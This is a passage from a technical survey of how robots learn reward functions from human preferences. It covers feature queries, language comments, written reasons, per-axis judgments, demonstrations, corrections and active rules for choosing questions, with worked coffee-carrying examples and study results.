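Suppose the robot shows two equally fast motions. One stays clear of the laptop and keeps the cup level, and the other passes close to the laptop and tilts the cup. Ann has weights of 3 for clearance and 1 for a level cup, and Ben has weights of 1 and 3. If both features are 1 for the better motion and 0 for the worse one, Ann and Ben each pick the better motion 98% of the time, so the choice doesn't help the robot tell their preferences apart. But Ann names clearance as the reason 88% of the time, and Ben does so 12% of the time. If the robot initially treated the two sets of weights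 as equally likely, it would assign an 88% probability to Ann's weights after the answer "clearance".

The method treats the verdict and the reason as separate evidence, which is a mistake when one follows from the other. In the original coffee question, clearance is the only feature that favours A, so anyone who picks A will presumably name clearance. The program would still count the reason as new evidence and move the belief to 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01, as if the person had answered the comparison twice. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative model that would avoid this by allowing only reasons consistent with the verdict.

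One study tested feature queries on driving, with seven features such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulation, the robot learned faster with feature queries than with comparisons alone, even when the simulated people made mistakes. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic scenes, 74% of their choices were for the driving that the robot had learned with feature queries. Both methods used the same number of questions, but each feature query could produce two answers, so part of the advantage may come from the extra answers.

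More surprisingly, people's verdicts in a pilot study followed their estimated rewards much more closely when they also had to give a reason (β was 5.65, compared with 1.6 for comparisons alone). Basu and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been easier, because their program favoured pairs that differed in only a few features. Participants in the main study did say that thinking about the features helped them compare, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7.

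People don't always know why they prefer something, so the researchers also let them answer "I don't know" about the feature. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this raised the probability the robot gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also accounted for these answers when choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected the better model of the person to help, and suspect that it interacts badly with their rule for selecting questions.

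Feature queries require features that people can understand. "Distance to other cars" is easy to offer as an answer, but a feature that a neural network learned from raw data may have no name.

### Asking what to change

People can also explain what they want without comparing trajectories. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person sees one trajectory and types how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove".

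Before anyone can use the system, it needs to learn how such sentences relate to motion. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a pretrained language model turns the sentence into another list, ψ (psi). Training then reduces this penalty:

loss = −log σ(ψ · [φ(B) − φ(A)])

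where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model. The penalty is small when the sentence points in the same direction as the change from A to B. (The language model only interprets what people type. A later section covers models that answer for them.)

One comment on a trajectory produces several comparisons. The program adds ψ to the trajectory's φ to represent an imaginary trajectory with the requested change, and records that the person prefers it to the one they saw. It also treats this change as more helpful than the changes in other comments the person could have made, because someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed, and presumably chose what mattered more.

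Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon hanging near a pan. Each gave 20 comments and answered 20 comparisons, and half the group started with comments while the other half started with comparisons. In a survey afterwards, the comment method scored 23.9% higher on average. People also spent 11.3% less time per query when giving comments, including typing, because they had only one trajectory to watch. The trajectories the robot learned from comments received significantly better ratings over the course of the session.

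Hirota and colleagues also asked which methods were convenient. Eight people found comparisons convenient and six found comments convenient, although nine found comments time-efficient and only one found comparisons time-efficient. Typing a useful remark takes more thought than pressing a button, even when it is quicker overall. The robot chose trajectories at random for both methods, so the study doesn't show whether comments would beat well-chosen comparisons. In a further study with ten people, choosing the trajectories actively didn't improve learning by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because there were only 32 to choose from.

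The system was also trained specifically for this kitchen, on 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and it can't use comments about objects that weren't in its training data. It isn't designed for vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" either. Even a clear comment gives the system a direction but no distance. Training keeps every ψ at roughly the same length, so "a little farther" and "much farther" should produce changes of similar size.

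### Adding a written reason to a comparison

Written reasons can also help when a robot has many comparisons but learns the wrong cause of a person's preferences from them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red in training, a neural network may learn to reward redness. A short reason, such as "the cube is larger", should lead the network to reward size instead.

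Their method again represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers in a shared space. It splits each trajectory's φ into a part that points along the reason ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The network is then trained to predict the person's choice using only the reward from φ_reason. A strict version also penalises any difference between the two options in the reward from φ_rest. A looser version allows such differences but trains the network so that the reason accounts for more of the choice. It suits people who have several reasons at once.

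The researchers trained both versions in simulation, then swapped the colours of the cubes. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a network that learned from two tasks without reasons ranked 60% of the new pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the strict version. With four tasks and camera images as input, the strict version scored at least 96% on every task, while the network without reasons scored between 53% and 87%. But on one task, with object positions as input instead of images, the network without reasons did slightly better.

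Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78% accuracy on the picking task, so a person might not have to explain every choice. But programs generated all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. The results show that a network can make good use of accurate reasons, but not how often people give accurate ones or how long it takes them.

### Letting people name their own criteria

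In *Freeform Preference Learning*, Torne and colleagues go further and drop the overall verdict. Annotators watch videos of two complete attempts side by side and judge them separately on several *axes*, such as speed, hygiene or quality of placement. For the toast attempts, they could say that the first had better placement and the second was more hygienic, without deciding which fault was worse.

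The annotators can describe the axes in their own words. A separate reward model for each axis would treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as unrelated, so the method uses one network that takes the description as an input. It trains the network by reducing this loss:

L = −E [ Σₖ log σ( (2yₖ − 1) · [r(τᵢ | lₖ) − r(τⱼ | lₖ)] ) ]

Here τᵢ and τⱼ are the two trajectories, lₖ is the description of axis k, and r(τ | lₖ) is the network's score for a trajectory on that axis. The answer yₖ is 1 if the annotator prefers τᵢ and 0 if they prefer τⱼ, so (2yₖ − 1) is +1 or −1. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for each axis, summed over the axes the annotator used and averaged (E) over all pairs. If the annotator judges the two trajectories equal on an axis, the method discards that answer, although the model with δ could have learned from it.

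The network then scores every recorded attempt on every axis. A second network learns to imitate the attempts, with these scores included in its instructions. Its training data includes bad attempts with low scores as well as good ones with high scores, so the user asks for high scores to get good behaviour.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real arm: putting a cube in one of three bowls, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. They compared it with behaviour cloning, which imitates the original demonstrations, filtered behaviour cloning, which also imitates the robot's own successful attempts, and two versions that learned from overall verdicts. One version received verdicts on as many pairs as the new method used. The other received about as many verdicts as the new method had axis labels, except on the shorts task, where collecting that many would have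 been impractical. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall verdicts, matched by labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Overall verdicts, matched by pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
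| Behaviour cloning | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The new method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. The cube task inflates this average because it tests whether a user can direct the robot to a particular bowl, which the other methods didn't allow. Without that task, the margin is about 33 points. The toast results are the best evidence that overall verdicts are ambiguous, since about five times as many verdicts raised the success rate only from 0 to 10%.

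In the first of two further tasks, both simulated, the robot had to place two objects in the right boxes in the right order. The new method succeeded 84% of the time and the better of the two overall-verdict versions 79%, a difference within the margin of error. In the second task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although the demonstrations included fast placements only on the left-hand peg. The new method combined the two axes and placed the nut on the right-hand peg in about 253 time steps, while the overall-verdict versions took more than 390. In both simulations, the new method also beat a method that learned from success and failure, and one that used the same axis scores but averaged them into a single number.

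In the real-robot study, only the toast task was freeform, with annotators writing their own axes and using 41 different labels. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for the other three tasks. Annotators produced each label about 1.85 times faster than an overall verdict, because they could judge several axes after watching a pair once. But with about five labels per pair, labeling a pair would still take two to three times as long as giving an overall verdict.

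Judging each axis separately also leaves out the trade-off that the coffee question was meant to measure. If a person says that A is safer and B is faster, the robot learns nothing about how much speed they would give up for safety. Whoever sets the target scores has to choose that trade-off when the robot is in use. Torne and colleagues call automating this choice an important direction for future work.

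### When to begin with a demonstration

A comparison helps the robot refine a rough idea of what the person wants, but it is a slow way to form that idea. Palan and colleagues therefore start with a demonstration. They assume that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards:

P(demonstration | w) ∝ exp(β_D w·φ(demonstration))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β_D sets how closely demonstrations follow the person's reward. The robot updates its belief using this formula and Bayes' rule, then starts asking comparison questions. With a low β_D, a clumsy demonstration can shift the belief without ruling out much.

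In three simulated tasks, a robot that started with one demonstration learned as much from ten comparisons as a robot that started with none learned from 20 to 35. In the simulated arm task, however, three demonstrations worked less well than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

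Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. They tried both five demonstrations alone and one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after the combined method, and more of them wanted to use that method again. After demonstrations alone, the arm sometimes prioritized avoiding the block so heavily that it never tried to reach the target. But people didn't find the combined method easier. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one participant found the questions hard to understand.

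The robot can also keep the demonstration as an option in later questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one carries over to the next round. In simulation this helped most when the demonstration was poor, because the new trajectories could easily improve on it.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration is *passive* data, because the robot doesn't choose what the person shows. It therefore provides the same information whenever it arrives. The robot does choose its questions, and it can choose better ones if it has already seen the demonstration. If D is the demonstration and I is the expected information about the weights, then:

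I(D) + I(answers to questions chosen after seeing D) ≥ I(D) + I(answers to questions chosen before seeing D)

Both sides of the inequality count only what the answers add to the demonstration. The inequality holds for a single question, since the robot picks the best one given what it knows. The argument is weaker for a series of questions, because the robot plans only one question ahead, and the choice that looks best now can occasionally lead to a worse series. In simulations of four tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all made a much larger difference, especially in the first few questions.

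### Treating corrections as comparisons

People also express preferences after teaching has ended. Someone who sees a robot arm heading for a laptop may stop it and guide it around the laptop without being asked. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn such corrections into comparisons, using 876 corrections from 120 people.

The simplest comparison is between the path the person chose and the path the robot had planned from that point. The person preferred their own path, but it may have been only an acceptable way out of a bad situation rather than the best possible path. The program can compare the average value of each path, or divide each path into 30 points and compare them point by point. The 30 comparisons all come from one decision, so a robot that treated them as independent answers would become far too confident. To infer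 a person's goal from the comparisons, Wang and Fitzgerald average the evidence over all pairs, so that a correction doesn't count for more just because it produces more pairs.

When the person steps in is also informative. One hypothesis is that the person thinks the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until they intervene, so they prefer each moment to the next. Another is that the robot does well at first, reaches a peak and then gets worse. Nobody observes the peak, so the program alternates between estimating when it occurred and updating the value function.

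Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it worked well for predicting corrections. A system that learned a separate value function from each set did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections it had never seen.

Corrections require no extra questions, but the robot has to do something the person dislikes before it can learn from one. It also can't choose what the corrections will be about. A robot that never goes near the laptop will receive no corrections about laptops, so it would have to ask about them.

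### Matching the question to the situation

Each limit in this table is the most information one answer could provide if every answer were equally likely and people made no mistakes.

| Form | Limit per answer | What the person does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 bit | Watches two motions and names the better one | The motions differ in one or two ways |
| Comparison with "about equal" | 1.6 bits | The same, with the option of a tie | Many of the choices are close |
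| Best of K | log₂ K bits | Watches K motions and picks one | People can take in each option at a glance |
| Ranking of K | log₂ K! bits | Watches K motions and orders them | Few options, or several people sharing a robot |
| Graded comparison | log₂ of the number of grades | Judges how large the difference is | The program can learn how each person uses the scale |
| Comparison with a feature query | 3.8 bits with seven features | Also names the feature that mattered most | The features have names that people understand |
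| Comment on one motion | No fixed limit | Watches one motion and types a change | The person knows what is wrong, and the system has trained on similar comments |
| Comparison with a written reason | No fixed limit | Also explains the choice | Irrelevant details, such as colour, coincide with what people prefer |
| Comparison on each axis | 1 bit per axis | Watches two motions and judges several qualities | Long tasks that can go well in one way and badly in another |
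| Demonstration before questions | No fixed limit | Performs the task once | The person can operate the robot at least roughly |
| Correction | No fixed limit | Stops the robot and redirects it | The robot is already working under supervision |

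## Choosing the next question

A robot with 100 stored motions can ask about 4,950 different pairs, and most would teach it very little, so it needs a rule for scoring possible questions. Finding the best series of questions is intractable in general, so most programs are greedy, meaning they look only for the best next question.

### Ruling out as many candidates as possible

The rule in the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues, ruling out as many candidate reward functions as possible, is called *volume removal*. Since people make mistakes, the program counts partial elimination. In the coffee example, a hurried person picks the slow, wide motion with probability 0.12, so the answer A removes 88% of that candidate's share of the belief. Averaged over all candidates, an answer q removes a share of 1 − P(q), where P(q) is the probability that the robot gave to that answer beforehand. The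 robot doesn't know which answer it will hear, so it averages again:

expected volume removed = Σ_q P(q) [1 − P(q)] = 1 − Σ_q P(q)²

The sum of squares is smallest when all the answers are equally likely. The rule therefore selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict. But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score.

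The probabilities of K answers add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, and no question can score more than 1 − 1/K. If all K options are the same trajectory, everyone picks each one with probability 1/K, whatever their weights. The question then gets the maximum score, 1 − 1/K, even though the answer contains no information about the person.

In practice, a program estimates the probabilities from a sample of weight lists and looks for the question that minimises

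Σ_q (Σ_w P(q | w))²

Suppose the sample consists of the careful, balanced and hurried candidates. For the useful coffee question, the probabilities of answer A add up to 0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12 = 1.5, and those of answer B also add up to 1.5, so the score is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. For two identical motions, each sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the score is again 4.5. (The published proof squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging. By that version of the formula, the identical pair scores 0.50 and the useful question only 0.31.)

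Volume removal had worked well in earlier studies despite this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best question, which usually gets stuck at a local optimum, a question that scores higher than all similar ones but not the highest overall. Such a question can be more informative than the one with the highest score.

Even when the options aren't identical, they can be too similar to tell apart. Suppose a robot is learning how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at first. Volume removal may offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, even though nobody can see the difference, because a reliable answer would cut the range in half.

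### Counting the person's uncertainty too

The 2019 paper replaces volume removal with *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty from an answer. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The definition is:

information gain = H(weights) − E[H(weights | answer)]

E stands for the average over possible answers. The answer tells the robot as much about the weights as the weights would tell it about the answer, so the same quantity can also be written as:

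information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | weights)]

Here E is the average over candidates. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person would have little doubt about it.

The next table compares four questions about the coffee task, assuming equal prior probabilities and β = 1. The brackets show each motion's clearance and speed. For volume removal, a lower score is better.

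| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and wide (1, 0) or fast and direct (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 | 4.5 |
| Slightly wider (0.6, 0.4) or slightly faster (0.4, 0.6) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 4.5 |
| Two identical motions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Better on both features (1, 1) or worse on both (0, 0) | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 | 8.7 |

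For the first question, careful and hurried people each have an uncertainty of 0.527 bits and balanced people have 1 bit, for an average of 0.685 bits. Volume removal can't distinguish the first three questions, but it does reject the last one. That question is easy to answer but pointless because everyone would give the same answer.

In simulations with 100 simulated people, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially on the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Information gain may therefore help people mainly by avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal produces.

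Choosing questions by information gain also limits how much the robot loses by planning only one question ahead. If the robot chooses from a finite set of questions and sampling errors are negligible, a greedy series ln(1/ε) times as long as the best possible series gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best series' information. To guarantee 95% of that information, the robot might have to ask three times as many questions.

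A designer can also subtract a cost from each question's score. One cost that the researchers tested favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret. (The same calculation provides a stopping rule, which a later section covers.)

### Trying both rules on people

Bıyık and colleagues then compared the two rules in a user study. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch, a real mobile robot with one arm. In each experiment, each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced them.

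After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three experiments (p < 0.005). They also reported whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish, and information gain largely avoided them. This difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot, but not for the Fetch.

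At the end of the two simulated experiments, participants saw the best trajectory according to each learned reward. They significantly preferred the one from the reward learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this test on the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

This is good evidence that people find the questions easier, and reasonable evidence that the robot learns more from them. However, before the questions began, the participants ranked the features, described in plain language, so that they would answer consistently. People without that preparation might answer both kinds of question less consistently.

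The program also calculates a person's uncertainty from an assumed choice model rather than measuring it, and the result depends heavily on the model's settings. The main coffee question is worth 0.315 bits, but it would be worth 0.67 bits with β = 5 and 0.005 bits with β = 0.1. The program may also rate a question as easy when the person would find it hard. If clearance has a large weight, the model predicts a confident choice between a gap of 10 centimetres and one of 15, even if the person is standing where both look the same. The researchers acknowledge that the method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

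### Learning only what changes the robot's behaviour

A robot can gain information it has no use for. Suppose the arm can pass the laptop only by the slow, wide route or the fast, direct one. Before any questions, each route has an expected reward of 2. After answer A, the wide route has an expected reward of 2.51, and after answer B, the direct route does. The question therefore improves the expected result by 0.51.

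Now suppose a third route has a clearance of 0.9 and a speed of 0.9. It is worth 3.6 to careful, balanced and hurried people, so the robot should take it whoever it is working for. The coffee question still provides 0.315 bits, but neither answer would change what the robot does.

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) give two general reasons for this kind of waste. Many different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. Some weights matter only in rare situations, such as the weight on avoiding a vase that the arm hardly passes. A question that yields one bit about the vase has the same information gain as a question that yields one bit about the laptop.

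The alternative is to value an answer by the behaviour it changes:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (expected reward of the best plan after that answer) − (expected reward of the best plan now)

Chajewska and colleagues used this principle for medical decisions. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) apply it to a robot that can ask only one question, with k possible responses. They show that the robot can always find a best question among those whose options are plans it could carry out. If it took any other question and replaced each response with the plan it would follow after hearing that response, the new question would be at least as useful.

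There are usually far too many plans to try every combination, so their program builds the question one option at a time. It starts with the plan that is best on average under the current belief. It then adds the plan that offers the largest expected improvement over the options already in the question:

Σ_r P(r) × max[V_r(new plan) − V_r(best plan already included), 0]

Here r is a candidate reward function and V_r is a plan's expected total reward under it. A new plan gets credit only for the people it would serve better than the existing options. For a two-option question, this procedure guarantees at least 75% of the best possible expected reward.

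A complete plan specifies what the robot would do in every situation, which is too much for a person to compare. The program therefore asks about short trajectories instead, choosing the set for which the person's answer best predicts which plan they would have picked.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated driving task with five possible users. Three want to avoid other cars, and two of those also prefer a particular lane. The fourth likes to hit other cars, and the fifth likes to change lanes just before a collision. If the robot can show only two trajectories, it should use them to find out whether the user wants to hit another car. A rule that picks the most different trajectories shows the far left and far right lanes instead. With two options, the new method did better than a rule that maximizes the change in belief, but that rule did as well when there were more options.

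The advantage also shrinks when the robot can ask many questions, because simply halving the number of remaining candidates each time soon gives it enough information to plan well. Zhang and colleagues assume that people know what they want and never make mistakes in their answers, so their results don't show how well the method works when answers are noisy.

Wilde and colleagues proposed a related rule in 2020, called maximum regret. (Regret here means reward loss, the amount by which the robot's behaviour falls short of the best behaviour for that person.) As Ellis and colleagues describe it, the robot looks for two weight lists, a and b, that are both plausible but would be costly to confuse. It scores each pair as

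P(a) P(b) [R_a(ξ_a) − R_a(ξ_b) + R_b(ξ_b) − R_b(ξ_a)]

where ξ_a and ξ_b are the best trajectories under each list. The person then compares those two trajectories. With two routes past the laptop, the careful and hurried candidates score (1/9) × (2 + 2) = 0.44, while the careful and balanced candidates score only 0.22. The robot therefore asks the original coffee question. If the third route is available, it is best for everyone, and every pair scores zero.

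Maximum regret finds the best trajectory faster than information gain, but the robot must work out the best trajectory for every set of weights it considers. For a complicated arm, this calculation is slow, and the robot must repeat it many times. The rule is also suited only to finding the best trajectory.

Ellis and colleagues offer a more general rule, in which the designer supplies a function f that measures how closely two reward functions agree. The robot then chooses the question that maximises

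E_answer E_{w, w′ | answer} [f(R_w, R_w′)]

In words, the program takes each possible answer, draws two weight lists from the belief updated with that answer, and checks how well their rewards agree. If f compares rankings of trajectories, the robot stops gaining from questions once all the plausible weights rank the trajectories the same way. Another version of f checks whether the rewards predict the same answers from people, and a third checks whether they are equivalent after adjustments that don't affect the best behaviour. The researchers also rearranged the formula so that the program needs samples only from the current belief, rather than new samples for every possible answer to every possible question.

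In tests on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, this rule beat information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The typical improvement was smaller, but one would expect a large advantage in transfer because f can take the new setting into account. For example, a robot might ask its questions in a simulator and then work in a kitchen where different features matter.

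The designer has to predict that kitchen correctly, however. If the third coffee route is blocked tomorrow, a robot that learned only what mattered today won't know whether to take the slow route or the fast one. Information gain wastes some questions, but it prepares the robot for situations that nobody anticipated. (Merker and colleagues choose questions about underspecified features, an approach that a later section covers.)

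### Preparing several questions at once

A good rule for choosing questions is of little use if the person has to wait a long time for each one, as they did with Palan and colleagues' program. A program can save time by scoring a fixed pool of trajectory pairs instead of designing new trajectories for every question. The simulations in *Asking Easy Questions* used a pool of 500,000 random pairs. But the program still has to update its belief and score the pool again after every answer.

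Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, reduce the time a person waits between questions by choosing them in batches, usually of ten. The person can answer the whole batch without a pause, or several people with similar preferences can share it. But the robot usually needs more questions in total, because it can't use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question.

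The ten questions with the highest individual scores usually make a poor batch, because they tend to be near copies. Ideally, the program would calculate the information gain of every possible batch, but this is impractical because even a pool narrowed to 200 questions allows about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten.

The paper therefore offers several shortcuts. One method finds the two most similar questions in the pool, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain. Another sorts the questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. The method that learned best uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For a batch of two questions, with information gains g₁ and g₂, the score is proportional to

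g₁² g₂² (1 − s²)

where s is the similarity of the questions, from 0 to 1. The program calculates it from the differences in features between the two options in each question. Two questions worth 0.3 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, score about 0.0008. A question worth 0.3 bits and a different one worth 0.2, with a similarity of 0.2, score about 0.0035. The program therefore prefers the second pair, although its questions contain less information when scored separately. For larger batches, it adds one question at a time, always picking the one that raises the score most.

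### Changing the scene as well as the motions

A fixed pool limits the robot to questions generated in advance. Random motions rarely include a sensible way to carry coffee past a laptop, and if the scene has no laptop on the table, no motion can reveal how much the person cares about one. CRED, a method by Tung and colleagues, generates new trajectories and scenes.

To generate trajectories, the program samples many weight lists from its belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another. For each list, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those were the person's true weights, which the researchers call counterfactual reasoning. Each trajectory is therefore something that a plausible person would want, as in the maximum-regret rule. Unlike that rule, CRED then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest.

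An outer search changes the scene. In the tabletop task, it moves objects such as a laptop, a phone and a pair of glasses. In a delivery task, it changes the surfaces of the streets, for instance from grass to gravel. Trying every scene would take too long, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scenes already tried to predict which others are likely to produce a good question.

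The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. With ten simulated people per task, CRED reached 0.998 on a moon-landing task, 0.979 on the tabletop task and 0.906 on the delivery task. It passed 0.95 after four questions on the moon-landing task and ten on the tabletop task. A method that explores around the current best guess levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the new scenes or the counterfactual trajectories made learning slower or less accurate.

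Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The table gives the median results. Participants rated how easy the comparisons were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, delivery | Ease of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random motions in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Exploring around the best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

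The differences in correlation between CRED and the other methods were all statistically significant, except with random motions on the tabletop task. Random motions had also done well in the delivery simulations, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features. But real people, unlike simulated ones, found them harder to compare.

The researchers assigned participants their goals, such as keeping the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and scored the results against exact weights the researchers had chosen. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned goal to CRED in six questions, but not that their own goals would be as clear. The method is also slow to compute because it must plan a new set of trajectories for every scene it considers. If the person wants to watch a real arm, someone also has to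 rearrange the table to match each scene.

### Building the best pair directly

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this searching by calculating what the best question would look like. Its method, Info-Synth, also changes the choice model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people become more confident as the gap in reward widens, so a program that maximises information gain tends to choose extreme options. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people struggle to choose not only when options are too similar but also when they are so different that there is no common basis for comparison.

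Their model represents the person's ideal as a point w in the space of possible options, and assumes that people prefer whichever option is closer to it. The probability of choosing p over q is

P(p) = Φ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) )

where Φ is an S-shaped curve and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two squared distances, and the bottom grows as the options move away from the ideal. Unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, two options that are both far from what the person wants therefore produce an almost random answer.

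If the robot's belief about w follows a normal distribution, the best question compares two options on opposite sides of the robot's current estimate, in the direction where it is most uncertain. As a rough guide, each option's distance from the estimate should equal the square root of the belief's total variance. For example, if the robot thinks the ideal clearance from a laptop is 20 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5, it should compare clearances of about 15 and 25 centimetres. As the robot becomes more certain, it moves the options closer together. In practice, the program uses a quick numerical search to adjust the distance to the noise level.

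Calculating a question this way takes a number of steps proportional to S × d², where S is the number of samples from the belief and d is the number of dimensions. Scoring a pool of P pairs takes a number proportional to P × S × d. With 500 options in ten dimensions, there are 124,750 pairs, so the direct calculation takes roughly 12,000 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. If the robot can offer only options from a fixed list, the program also has to find the closest suitable pair, which offsets some of this reduction.

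The researchers used Info-Synth to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. The options were settings that determine how sharply the robot corrects its course. The robot followed the intended path more accurately with the settings learned through Info-Synth than with those learned from random questions. Scoring a pool of questions sometimes worked equally well but took more computation. Controller tuning is a favourable case because an engineer can try any setting directly. For the coffee task, the program would still need a planner to find a motion with a clearance of exactly 15 centimetres, and such a motion might not exist.

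### Asking well when the reward is a neural network

All these rules need samples from the robot's belief, which are easy to draw when the reward function has only four weights. A neural network has thousands or millions, so programs commonly train several networks on the same answers and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Training several networks is slow, and even five are a small sample of the possible reward functions.

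Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, rely on evidence that a network can learn many tasks even if its weights can change in only a few directions. They write the full list of weights θ as

θ = A z + θ*

Here θ* is a starting point from a short training run, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A translates changes in z into changes in all the network's weights. The robot then only has to maintain a belief about z. Their networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A table of how the uncertainties of just these weights are related would need almost 17 million entries, compared with 40,000 for z.

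An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, updates the belief after each answer:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (actual answer − predicted answer)

The factor K is larger in directions where the robot is less certain. An answer changes the robot's estimate little if the robot predicted it, but can change it a lot otherwise. The filter uses only the latest answer, whereas the other methods in the comparison retrained on all the earlier answers.

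Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, navigating mazes and twirling a pen, with 60 questions per task. Overall, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as a group of five networks and more than 40 times as fast as a method that samples the last layer's weights. Of the three selection rules they compared, only information gain chose questions that worked at least as well as random ones for all five methods.

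Sixty questions is far fewer than Christiano and colleagues used per task, but the studies aren't directly comparable. The sixty answers came from a program, and the main experiments also used a small set of labelled comparisons to find the 200 directions. When crowdworkers gave the answers, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement between the workers, since their filter assumes a single person with one set of preferences.

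Robots trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the active methods. They matched or fell slightly below the performance achieved with the true reward, so the more accurate learned rewards made little difference to the robots' behaviour.

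## Using language and vision models to ask people less

In the methods described so far, the robot starts out knowing nothing about what people usually want. It shouldn't need several comparisons to learn that hardly anyone wants coffee on their laptop. Language models have learned much of this common knowledge from large collections of text, and vision-language models can apply it to images. Researchers use these models to propose features, to choose and word questions, and to answer questions in the person's place. Mistakes in the model's answers are the hardest to correct. If a model proposes a useless feature, the person's later answers can give it a weight near zero, but if the model supplies those answers too, the person's answers are no longer there to correct its mistakes.

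### Proposing features from a correction

Someone who sees an arm swing a full cup over the table might type "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses the language model GPT-4o to turn such remarks into changes to the robot's features. It works in three steps:

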